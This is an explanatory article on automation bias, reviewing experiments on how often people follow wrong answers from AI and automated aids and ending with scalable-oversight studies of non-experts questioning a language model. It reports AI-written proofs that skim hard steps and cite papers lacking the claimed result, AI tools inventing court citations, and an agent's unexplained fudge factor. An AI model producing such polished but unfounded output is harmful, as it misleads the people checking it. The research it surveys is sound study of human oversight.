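# Automation bias and the acceptance of striking neural-network results that cannot be checked

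## What automation bias is and when a result counts as uncheckable

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists described it in the 1990s, in studies of airline pilots whose flight computers had taken over much of the monitoring that crews used to do. Later studies also found it in medicine, among people reading scans and heart traces with a computer's help. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), have widened the range of answers that people take from machines. Researchers now use them to propose readings of lost scripts, reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, solve equations, and answer questions that the person asking could not have answered alone. Someone who doubts a result can sometimes find the right answer another way, but when nobody can, a wrong answer may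 go uncorrected for a long time.

### Commission and omission

The most cited definition of automation bias comes from a 1998 study of pilots by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes their definition, under which errors arise when people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and here the shortcut is to rely on the machine's output instead of looking for oneself.

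The shortcut leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite contradictory information. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because an automated checklist names it, even though the cockpit instruments show that the fire is in the other one. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the autopilot might let the aircraft drift off its altitude without an alarm, and the pilot might not notice that the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan. Both errors also occur in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students, found that participants acted on false alerts and overlooked dangerous prescriptions when the software raised no alert.

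Psychologists disagree about what causes automation bias. One account is that people skip checking to save effort, because the machine's answer makes it look unnecessary. The other is that people trust the machine too much because they think it is better than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form the person never consults the contrary evidence, and in the strong form the person sees it and follows the machine anyway.

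### How it differs from confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), the standard review, also includes interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing hypothesis. This bias can occur whatever the source of the evidence, whereas automation bias depends on the evidence coming from an automated system and need not involve the person's earlier opinion.

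When a machine disagrees with its user, automation bias should make the user switch to the machine's answer, while confirmation bias should make the user keep their own. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) set up this situation with 81 people. Each participant read a list of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A scripted AI voice then agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose and rated again. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after disagreement and in 1.2% after agreement. The researchers grant that deference to the machine alone would produce this pattern, since agreement gave participants no other diagnosis to switch to. Their main evidence for confirmation bias is the confidence ratings, which rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after disagreement.

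That small average fall combines a 0.36-point drop in confidence among participants who kept their diagnosis with a slight rise among those who switched, who were surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old one. So both tendencies seem to have affected the same people. The experiment cannot show how much harm they did, because the researchers measured only the AI's influence and not whether the diagnoses were correct.

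When the machine's output matches the user's own judgment, both biases push towards acceptance, and any error becomes hard to correct. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists, describes earlier work on ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI's output had confirmed it. These "false confirmations" made up two thirds of all the errors in that work.

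### How it differs from justified trust

Following a machine is often sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) draws on a 1997 scheme by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who distinguished the use of automation from misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse (imposing it without regard to the people affected). Good reliance is calibrated, meaning that trust matches the system's reliability in the given situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a stricter standard, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time will do well by most measures without showing any ability to tell its correct outputs from its errors.

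In one laboratory task, an automated aid improved overall performance but also produced automation bias. For *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students monitor gauges and a map in a simulated flight, some with an aid that announced events and some without. The aid failed to announce 6 events out of 100. Students with the aid missed more of those six than students without it, but they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 on average against 83.68. It was therefore reasonable to use the aid, but not to treat its silence as proof that nothing had happened. The students underestimated the aid's reliability in announcing events, putting it at about 81% when it was actually 94%. That fits the saved-effort account of automation bias better than the excessive-trust account.

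Skitka could count those misses because the experimenters knew when each event occurred. They had the ground truth, which is the correct answer as established independently of the system being tested. Every measurement of over-reliance needs ground truth, because over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Without it, nobody can tell directly whether people trust a system too much, so research on [how often people follow a wrong machine answer] has to use questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

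Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when every instrument reading is consistent with it has made a mistake without being biased. They treat evidence as accessible if a person with the right expertise could have recognised it with proper effort. Under a stricter reading, the condition would excuse almost anyone who accepts a result that cannot be checked. Accessible evidence often exists even when there is no known answer to check the result against. For example, the network may have failed on similar problems, or its method may produce equally impressive output from meaningless data. A researcher who could have discovered such a problem but did not try fits the weak form of the bias.

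They also accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify. This is true, but someone must first establish that reliability on cases with known answers. The resulting record applies to unverifiable cases only to the extent that they resemble the verified ones. People can easily believe a system is better than its record shows. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, expect inappropriate deference to grow when evaluators think the system knows more than they do, as people usually think when they consult a network on a problem nobody has solved.

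### Why a network's output carries no reasons

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody chose by hand. The input, such as an image or a sentence, is converted to a list of numbers and passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones on a large set of examples. The largest networks have many billions of weights. An engineer can read each weight and repeat each multiplication without finding the kind of reason for the output that a proof or a translator's notes would give. A language model, which is a network trained on text, will write out reasons on request, but the same network produces those reasons, and they can be wrong in the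 same way. *Measuring the Human Contribution* cites an experiment in which explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Research into the inner workings of networks has made some progress, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

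### The oracle problem

Since the reasons cannot be read off the network, confidence in its answer has to come from somewhere else. Software testers had run into the same difficulty by 1982, when the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker published *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. She questioned the assumption behind most testing that the tester, or some outside mechanism, can decide whether a program's output is correct. Testers call whatever makes that decision an oracle. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if deciding whether the output is correct would take an extraordinary amount of time.

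Her most important class of such programs is those that people write to find an answer nobody knows yet. She also included programs that produce more output than anyone can go through, and cases in which the tester has misunderstood what the program should do. The lack of any practical way to tell whether a program's output is correct became known as the oracle problem.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". A tester who knows that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400 can confirm this at once. For most real programs, the tester has no such rule at hand. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that without an automated oracle a human has to decide whether the output is correct.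 *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) adds that the only way to decide may be to redo the program's work, which is laborious for a tax calculation and impossible for a script that nobody can read.

Running without crashing is very weak evidence that a program is correct. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) describes this problem in physics simulations written by AI. For example, a simulation of waves can finish without an error and still show interference patterns that no real wave would make.

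Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend any given verdict: a written specification, a separately built program, a person's criteria, or only what a language model absorbed in training. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as test oracles, and in just over half, the verdict rested on no specification. They rank these sources by conceptual argument and did not measure which kind of oracle errs more often. Their question is still useful for judging a striking result from a neural network.

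### Grades of checkability

Ways of checking a result fall into rough grades. The strongest is a full certificate, which is extra output that lets others confirm an answer without finding it again. If a network proposes 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, regardless of how the network found them or whether anyone trusts it. A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem, because a computer can verify it line by line.

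A partial check tests for a property that every right answer has but a wrong answer might also have. Suppose a network predicts the temperature at every point of a heated metal plate. An engineer can put the prediction into the heat equation and compute the residual, the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy the equation. A large residual rules the prediction out, while a small one is encouraging but leaves open the possibility that the prediction is wrong, for instance because it assumes the wrong temperature along the plate's edge.

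Other problems allow comparison with an alternative solver, which is a person, instrument or program that can reach the answer without the network under test. For example, a network may estimate the drag on an aircraft wing in a second when a conventional simulation takes a day, and engineers can run the simulation on a sample of wings to see how often the two agree. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of an AI agent writing scientific software under a physicist's supervision, warns that such comparisons check the output but not the reason for it. A "fudge factor", a coefficient adjusted until the numbers match, can pass at the settings tested and fail elsewhere. The physicist caught one by asking whether it corresponded to any physical quantity. The comparison is also weaker when the alternative solver is not really independent, as when one language model writes several versions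 of a program and testers treat the answer they agree on as correct.

Some predictions, such as a forecast of Thursday's rain, can be checked only after the event. Weather forecasters build up a long record of these checks, which justifies trusting their next forecast before its outcome is known. A prediction about something that happens once a century has no such record to support it.

Some results cannot be checked at present. For example, a network might assign meanings to the signs of the Indus script, which people wrote in South Asia some four thousand years ago. No one has found an inscription that repeats an Indus text in a known language, and scholars do not agree on what language the signs record, if they record one. A reader can judge whether the proposed translation is internally consistent, but many wrong translations might be consistent too.

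A result can move between grades when new evidence makes a check possible. Michael Ventris announced a decipherment of Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, in 1952. Soon afterwards the archaeologist Carl Blegen applied it to a newly excavated tablet that Ventris had not used. In the deciphered text, the words for tripods and for cups with different numbers of handles appeared beside drawings of those objects.

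### The false acceptance rate

A check that falls short of a full certificate can go wrong in two ways. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls them the miss, when the tester believes a faulty program has passed, and the false alarm, when the tester believes a sound program has failed. The miss usually matters more for striking claims. A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results it would let through.

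A false acceptance rate that looks harmless can still leave most of the accepted claims false. Suppose that researchers using neural networks put forward 1,000 striking claims, of which 50 are true. A check that passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones accepts 45 true claims and 190 false ones. Only 19% of the 235 accepted claims are true, even though the check rejects four out of five false claims. If the check passed only 2% of the false claims, it would accept 19 of them, and about 70% of the accepted claims would be true.

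| | 20% false acceptance rate | 2% false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (of 50) | 45 | 45 |
| False claims accepted (of 950) | 190 | 19 |
| Share of accepted claims that are right | 19% | 70% |

In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are true, *s* the share of true claims that pass and *f* the false acceptance rate, then the share of accepted claims that are true is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In this example, lowering *f* helps more than raising *s*. Passing every true claim while keeping the 20% false acceptance rate would raise the share only from 19% to 21%. With *s* unchanged, *f* has to fall below about 4.7% for an accepted claim to be more likely true than false.

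The starting share of true claims matters as much. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were true, the lax check would accept 450 true claims and 100 false ones, so 82% of what it accepted would be right. A check that works well in a field of routine results can therefore fail badly in a field where few claims are true. People tend to overlook the starting share, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how this habit combines with errors in an AI's advice.

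Measuring a check's false acceptance rate requires running it on results that are known to be wrong. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* describes an easy way to make them by mechanically altering a correct answer, such as changing a number, swapping a name or inserting a negation. The resulting rate holds for errors of that sort, but a network's own errors may be subtler. Mughal and Bilal found that studies most often judged an oracle by its resemblance to a known oracle, and less often by whether it caught planted faults.

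When experts judge whether a network's result is plausible, they are applying a check of this kind, and its false acceptance rate is usually unknown. The check has some value, because, as Weyuker observed, testers who do not know the right answer can often still recognise an absurd one. But networks learn from examples of good output, so their mistakes are less likely to be absurd than those of an ordinary faulty program. Experts might accept 2% of such mistakes or 50%. Measuring the rate would require a set of wrong answers as polished as the network's own, and the ground truth to show that they are wrong.

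## How often people follow a wrong machine answer

Experimenters measure how often people follow wrong machine answers by giving participants a task, offering advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice. Recent experiments have produced rates from about 4% to 80%. Some of that range reflects real differences between people and tasks, but much of it comes from how researchers counted.

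### Early measurements

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the first measurements in 1999, using a simulated flight like the one in the previous section. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students who worked without it. Students also often followed the aid's wrong instructions, even though gauges they knew to be reliable showed otherwise.

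In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the research on automation bias, most of it from medicine. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which someone has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the medical studies in that review found rates between 6% and 11%. It also cites a pooled analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. That increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone got 20% of cases wrong, those given wrong advice would get about 25% wrong.

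### Recent experiments

Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations among 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories need before they run genetic tests on a sample. Two weeks later the experts estimated again with a neural network's prediction on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

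In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert switched from a right answer to a wrong one by following the network. In 29 others, following it corrected an expert's wrong answer. By this measure the network did slightly more harm than good, but the average distance from the true percentage fell, from 13.6 points to 11.7 when the experts had no time limit.

Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the network. Experts who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give estimates on different sides of 25% anyway, and no group in the experiment repeated the task without AI. A statistical model of the final estimates provides better evidence of the network's influence. It gave the network's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would tend to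 finish near 30%, above the 25% line. A ten-second limit did not make negative consultations more common, but the misled experts were wrong by 28 points on average under the limit, compared with 19 points without it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right in some trials and wrong in others, and could change their answer. In the easier trials, where they could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public did so 9.0% of the time.

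The researchers suggest that military training, including training with AI, made the cadets more careful. But the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The cadets were still more careful after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Training is a plausible explanation, but this comparison cannot confirm it because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

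*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. There was no AI, and the researchers had planted the errors themselves. The workers caught 82% of the errors that altered a figure's digits and 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

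Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as incorrect and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The result shows that a little extra work makes people accept more of a machine's answers, but not that they believe more of them, since a participant might have noticed an error and accepted the figure to avoid the typing.

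The highest rate comes from the first of three experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The experiment used puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The 238 participants could consult a chatbot on each of seven puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong one on others. When participants consulted it and got a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

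### How the denominator changes the rate

The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles on which participants chose to consult the chatbot. They consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would give a wrong answer, so they followed it on about 42% of all such puzzles. Many participants would also have been wrong without it. A separate group with no chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 31.5% for people with access to a faulty one, so the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

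The low rates in the other experiments have large denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% in the aircraft experiment are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates roughly doubled.

| Experiment | Behaviour counted | Denominator | Rate |
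|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right answer changed to a wrong one | All assisted assessments | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switch to the AI's wrong answer | All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switch to the AI's wrong answer | Easier trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Switch to the AI's wrong answer | All easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% |
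| Kahn and colleagues, public | Switch to the AI's wrong answer | Easier trials with wrong AI advice | 18.2% |
| Shaw and Nave | Chatbot's wrong answer adopted | Wrong-answer puzzles on which people consulted it | 79.8% |
| Shaw and Nave | Chatbot's wrong answer adopted | All wrong-answer puzzles | about 42% |

The pathologists' 7% would also be higher if calculated only from the assessments where a negative consultation was possible, meaning the expert was right at first and the network was wrong. If, say, 150 of the 560 assessments met that condition, the experts followed the network's wrong answer in 25% of them.

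A hospital that wants to know how often a system will introduce new errors should divide the number of those errors by the number of all cases. Someone who relies on human reviewers to catch a machine's mistakes needs the reviewers' false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they let through. Published rates of automation bias are often calculated over all cases, including those the machine got right, so they can make human review look safer than it is.

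### When people reject correct advice

People also reject good advice from machines. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own or another person's judgment to that of a more accurate algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it outperformed human forecasters. Rejecting correct output can be as dangerous as accepting wrong output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

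In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The researchers describe an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so cadets should have received such advice about 524 times in total. The analysis includes almost as many trials, 516, so it seems to include those in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If it does, many of the "rejections" are cases in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

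Stronger counter-evidence comes from studies of experts doing familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Most of the nine recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or gave experts a task unlike their usual one. Three studies did find the bias among experts doing realistic work, but the effect was much weaker.

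Ziadeh and Knoche think that many participants in the other studies had no reason to try. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and misjudging an imaginary criminal harms nobody. The survey covers few studies, and its subgroups add up to ten studies instead of nine, so the pattern is rough. The survey also doesn't show whether experts do better because they care about the result or because they know enough to spot a mistake. This matters for unsolved problems, because researchers working on them care a great deal about the result but may not know enough to spot a mistake.

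Doubting a machine may also help more in a laboratory than elsewhere. About 1,200 of the participants in the emissions experiment had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues report that people with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the scores were wrong, an error rate few people would tolerate in a real product.

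Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 55% and wrongly rejects 10%. If four out of seven figures are wrong, the sceptic judges 74% of the figures correctly and the enthusiast 70%. If only 5% were wrong, the sceptic would judge 80% correctly and the enthusiast 88%. The sceptic would still let fewer errors through, which might matter more than overall accuracy if each error did serious harm.

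### The cost of checking

One explanation for these results is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. On this account, people check a machine's answer when the loss they expect to avoid is greater than the effort. Let *q* be the probability that the answer is wrong, as the person sees it, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *d* the probability that a check would catch the error. If *c* is the cost of the check, it is worth doing when

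*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

For example, an accountant might think a figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost £500, and a check would catch 90% of errors. The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × £500, or £45. The accountant should do it if it takes half an hour, but probably not if it takes a day.

The account explains why people check reliable systems less. If the accountant thinks only 1% of figures are wrong, the same check is worth £4.50. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Skipping a check can therefore be a sensible choice that occasionally turns out badly. It becomes a bias when the person misjudges the quantities, for instance by treating a chatbot's confident tone as a sign that *q* is small.

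Something like this seems to have happened with the puzzles. Checking the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question takes seconds. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. Effort alone is therefore a poor explanation for skipping the check. People with access to the chatbot probably didn't feel that they had anything to check. Shaw and Nave found that they were more confident in their answers than people without it, at 77% against 65%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

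### Why explanations often fail to help

Developers often try to reduce over-reliance by having a system explain its answers. If people accept wrong answers because checking takes effort, an explanation should help only if it makes errors easier to find. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In some conditions the AI only named an exit, and in others it also showed a route.

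The marked route made little difference in easy mazes, because people could easily solve them themselves. In hard mazes it reduced over-reliance, because checking a marked route for walls is much quicker than solving the maze from scratch. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for a correct one.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not. A typical explanation lists the factors that most influenced a prediction. A bank that knows income had the largest influence on a credit score still cannot tell from this whether the borrower will repay. Such an explanation may still make the prediction look well founded, which lowers the user's estimate of *q* without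 raising *d*.

This would account for the mixed results of research on explanations. Ziadeh and Knoche found studies in which explanations raised people's confidence and others in which they raised doubts. They also note that when an AI marks a suspected tumour on a scan or an error in a student's essay, users can look at the marked spot and judge for themselves, but they have no comparable way to check an outcome it predicts from a table of numbers.

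### Trials of remedies

A common proposal is to have people judge before they see the machine's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people used AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions when they formed their own view first. They can then compare their judgment with the machine's answer, so they at least notice a disagreement. The procedure is similar to blind analysis, in which researchers fix every choice in an analysis before seeing the result, but it is weaker.

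Committing to an answer first offers limited protection, though. In the diagnosis experiment in the previous section, participants chose first and still switched in almost half of the trials when the AI disagreed. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment by Alan Wagner, Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in which people classified images as civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire a missile in a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. People's first judgments were mostly accurate, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed. Judging first also uses up much of the time the machine would have saved, and it may make people more attached to a wrong first answer.

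Warning people that an AI makes mistakes modestly reduces how often they follow its wrong answers. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended on which colour was more common, so students could check every recommendation by looking. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 40:60 mix of dark and light cells. On those ten samples, the error rate was 13% among students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% among those who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those who had no information about its accuracy.

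The researchers conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising accuracy. Their data give clearer support for warning students than for this choice of wording, since the two informed groups did not differ by a statistically reliable amount. Even the advantage over students with no information was reliable only in the second half of the assisted trials. The uninformed students later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate. But an overall error rate does not identify which answers are wrong, and these students followed the AI's errors most often.

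In a second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In a third, people who read the warning and used the AI still made more errors on this simple task than people who worked without the AI.

Warnings can also fail when people hold a strong belief that contradicts them. Scientific American reports that researchers at Boston University warned students about two of ChatGPT's weaknesses, summarising academic sources and doing complex maths. Students checked the summaries more often after the warning, but it had no significant effect on how often they checked the maths. Some said they trusted AI with maths, and some said they had too little time. The article also mentions a database of more than 1,400 court cases involving AI errors, many of them invented citations.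 In one case, a lawyer promised a court not to repeat the mistake and then cited more cases that did not exist. The count is weak evidence of how often lawyers are careless, because nobody knows how many used AI and checked its citations properly.

Evidence on bonuses is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance to win £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%, and it had no consistent effect. The offer was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person for ten tables, so the cost account would not predict much extra checking. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered 238 people 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. A control group of 212 got neither. People given the bonus and feedback still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with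 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because everyone who got the bonus also got the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them made the difference.

### When no effort would reveal the answer

In nearly all of these tasks, participants could have found the right answer by taking more care. Kahn and colleagues left their harder aircraft trials out of the accuracy analysis because the display hid one of the identifying features, so nobody could confirm whether the advice was right. Someone who reads a network's proposed translation of a lost script is always in that position. In the cost account, *d* is then close to zero for any direct check of the answer, so the check has almost no value, however large the loss from a mistake and however hard the person is willing to work.

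Remedies that make people try harder should therefore do little. The emissions experiment is slight evidence for this, since participants missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have failed because the task was too difficult, not because people lacked motivation. Feedback after each answer is impossible because nobody knows the correct answer. People can still make their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer, but if the two disagree, they have no way to test which is wrong.

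Warnings could still make people more cautious, but people who cannot tell good answers from bad ones will reject more of both. In the tissue experiment, the warning helped students reject bad advice without leading them to reject good advice, because they could look at each sample. Suppose a warning makes people accept half as many true claims and half as many false ones. By the formula in the previous section, a claim they accepted would be no more likely to be true than without the warning.

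Testing the method that produced the answer can still be worth the effort. A researcher who cannot check a network's reading of one script can run the same network on another script that scholars already read, and count its mistakes. That test takes its own amount of effort and has its own chance of exposing a faulty method, so the same inequality applies. But the researcher has to think of the test first, and has little reason to look for one when the answer already looks finished.

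## Judging answers to problems the evaluator cannot solve

An evaluator who cannot work out the right answer can only either judge a machine's answer by how it looks or accept it because the machine is usually right.

An answer's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of people evaluating language models, reports that they relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a model can supply without being right. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test in which about 30 expert referees reviewed mathematical proofs written by AI systems. The proofs tended to work through the routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Because most of such a proof is careful, the whole proof looks careful to anyone who doesn't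 understand the hard step well enough to notice the gap.

### Scalable oversight

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways a weaker judge, such as a person or a smaller model, can reliably check a stronger system. To test a method, experimenters need questions that they can answer but the judge cannot. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed using tasks at which specialists succeed but current models and unaided non-specialists fail. The non-specialists act as the judge, and the specialists supply the correct answers.

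In their own trial of this design, people chatted with an unreliable language model about exam questions from many subjects and about long passages they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the model did alone, and better than they did without its help. This suggested that people could reach better answers by questioning a model than the model gave by itself.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation for the gains on the exam questions: many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. In both the original data and a replication, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This gives no sign that cross-examining the model produced the gains, though it doesn't prove that talking did harm, since people may have talked longer about harder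 questions.

That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any skill at evaluating answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A person who knows 30 answers and guesses the rest will get about 48 right. A model gets 60 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, they will get 30 + 42 = 72 right. The improvement over the model comes entirely from what the person already knew, so it would vanish if the model learned those 30 answers too. No one has such knowledge of a script that no one can read. This strategy does not explain the gains on the long passages, where people may have contributed reading skills that the model lacked.

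### Questioning the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which the participants' own knowledge would help very little. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, or the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. They first chose an answer and stated how probable they thought it was. Half then read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model in a free conversation and answered again.

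Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but someone who accepted all of the model's original answers would have scored 75%. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds that participants gave to the model's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Participants could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but the conversation still made them more confident in the model's errors.

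Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model had produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation, despite its earlier mistake. Another 12 were due to causes such as a slip in entering the answer or a lucky guess. In the remaining 40, participants elicited contradictory replies from the model or pieced the answer together from what it wrote. Useful questioning therefore corrected about one error in five. Recchia and colleagues warn that such questioning would fail with a model whose wrong answers were consistent with each other.

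Reading arguments for both answers made people more cautious. On average, they raised the odds they gave the model's answer about threefold, rather than fivefold as people did without the arguments. They did better than that group when the model was wrong, but their final overall accuracy of 73% was not a statistically reliable improvement on the other group's 69%.

### Researching the answer

Participants in Study 1 spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. In Study 2, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and were paid $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated their initial view, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to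 look up to check its answer.

Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Each had done roughly 16 hours of research and scored no better than someone who accepted every answer.

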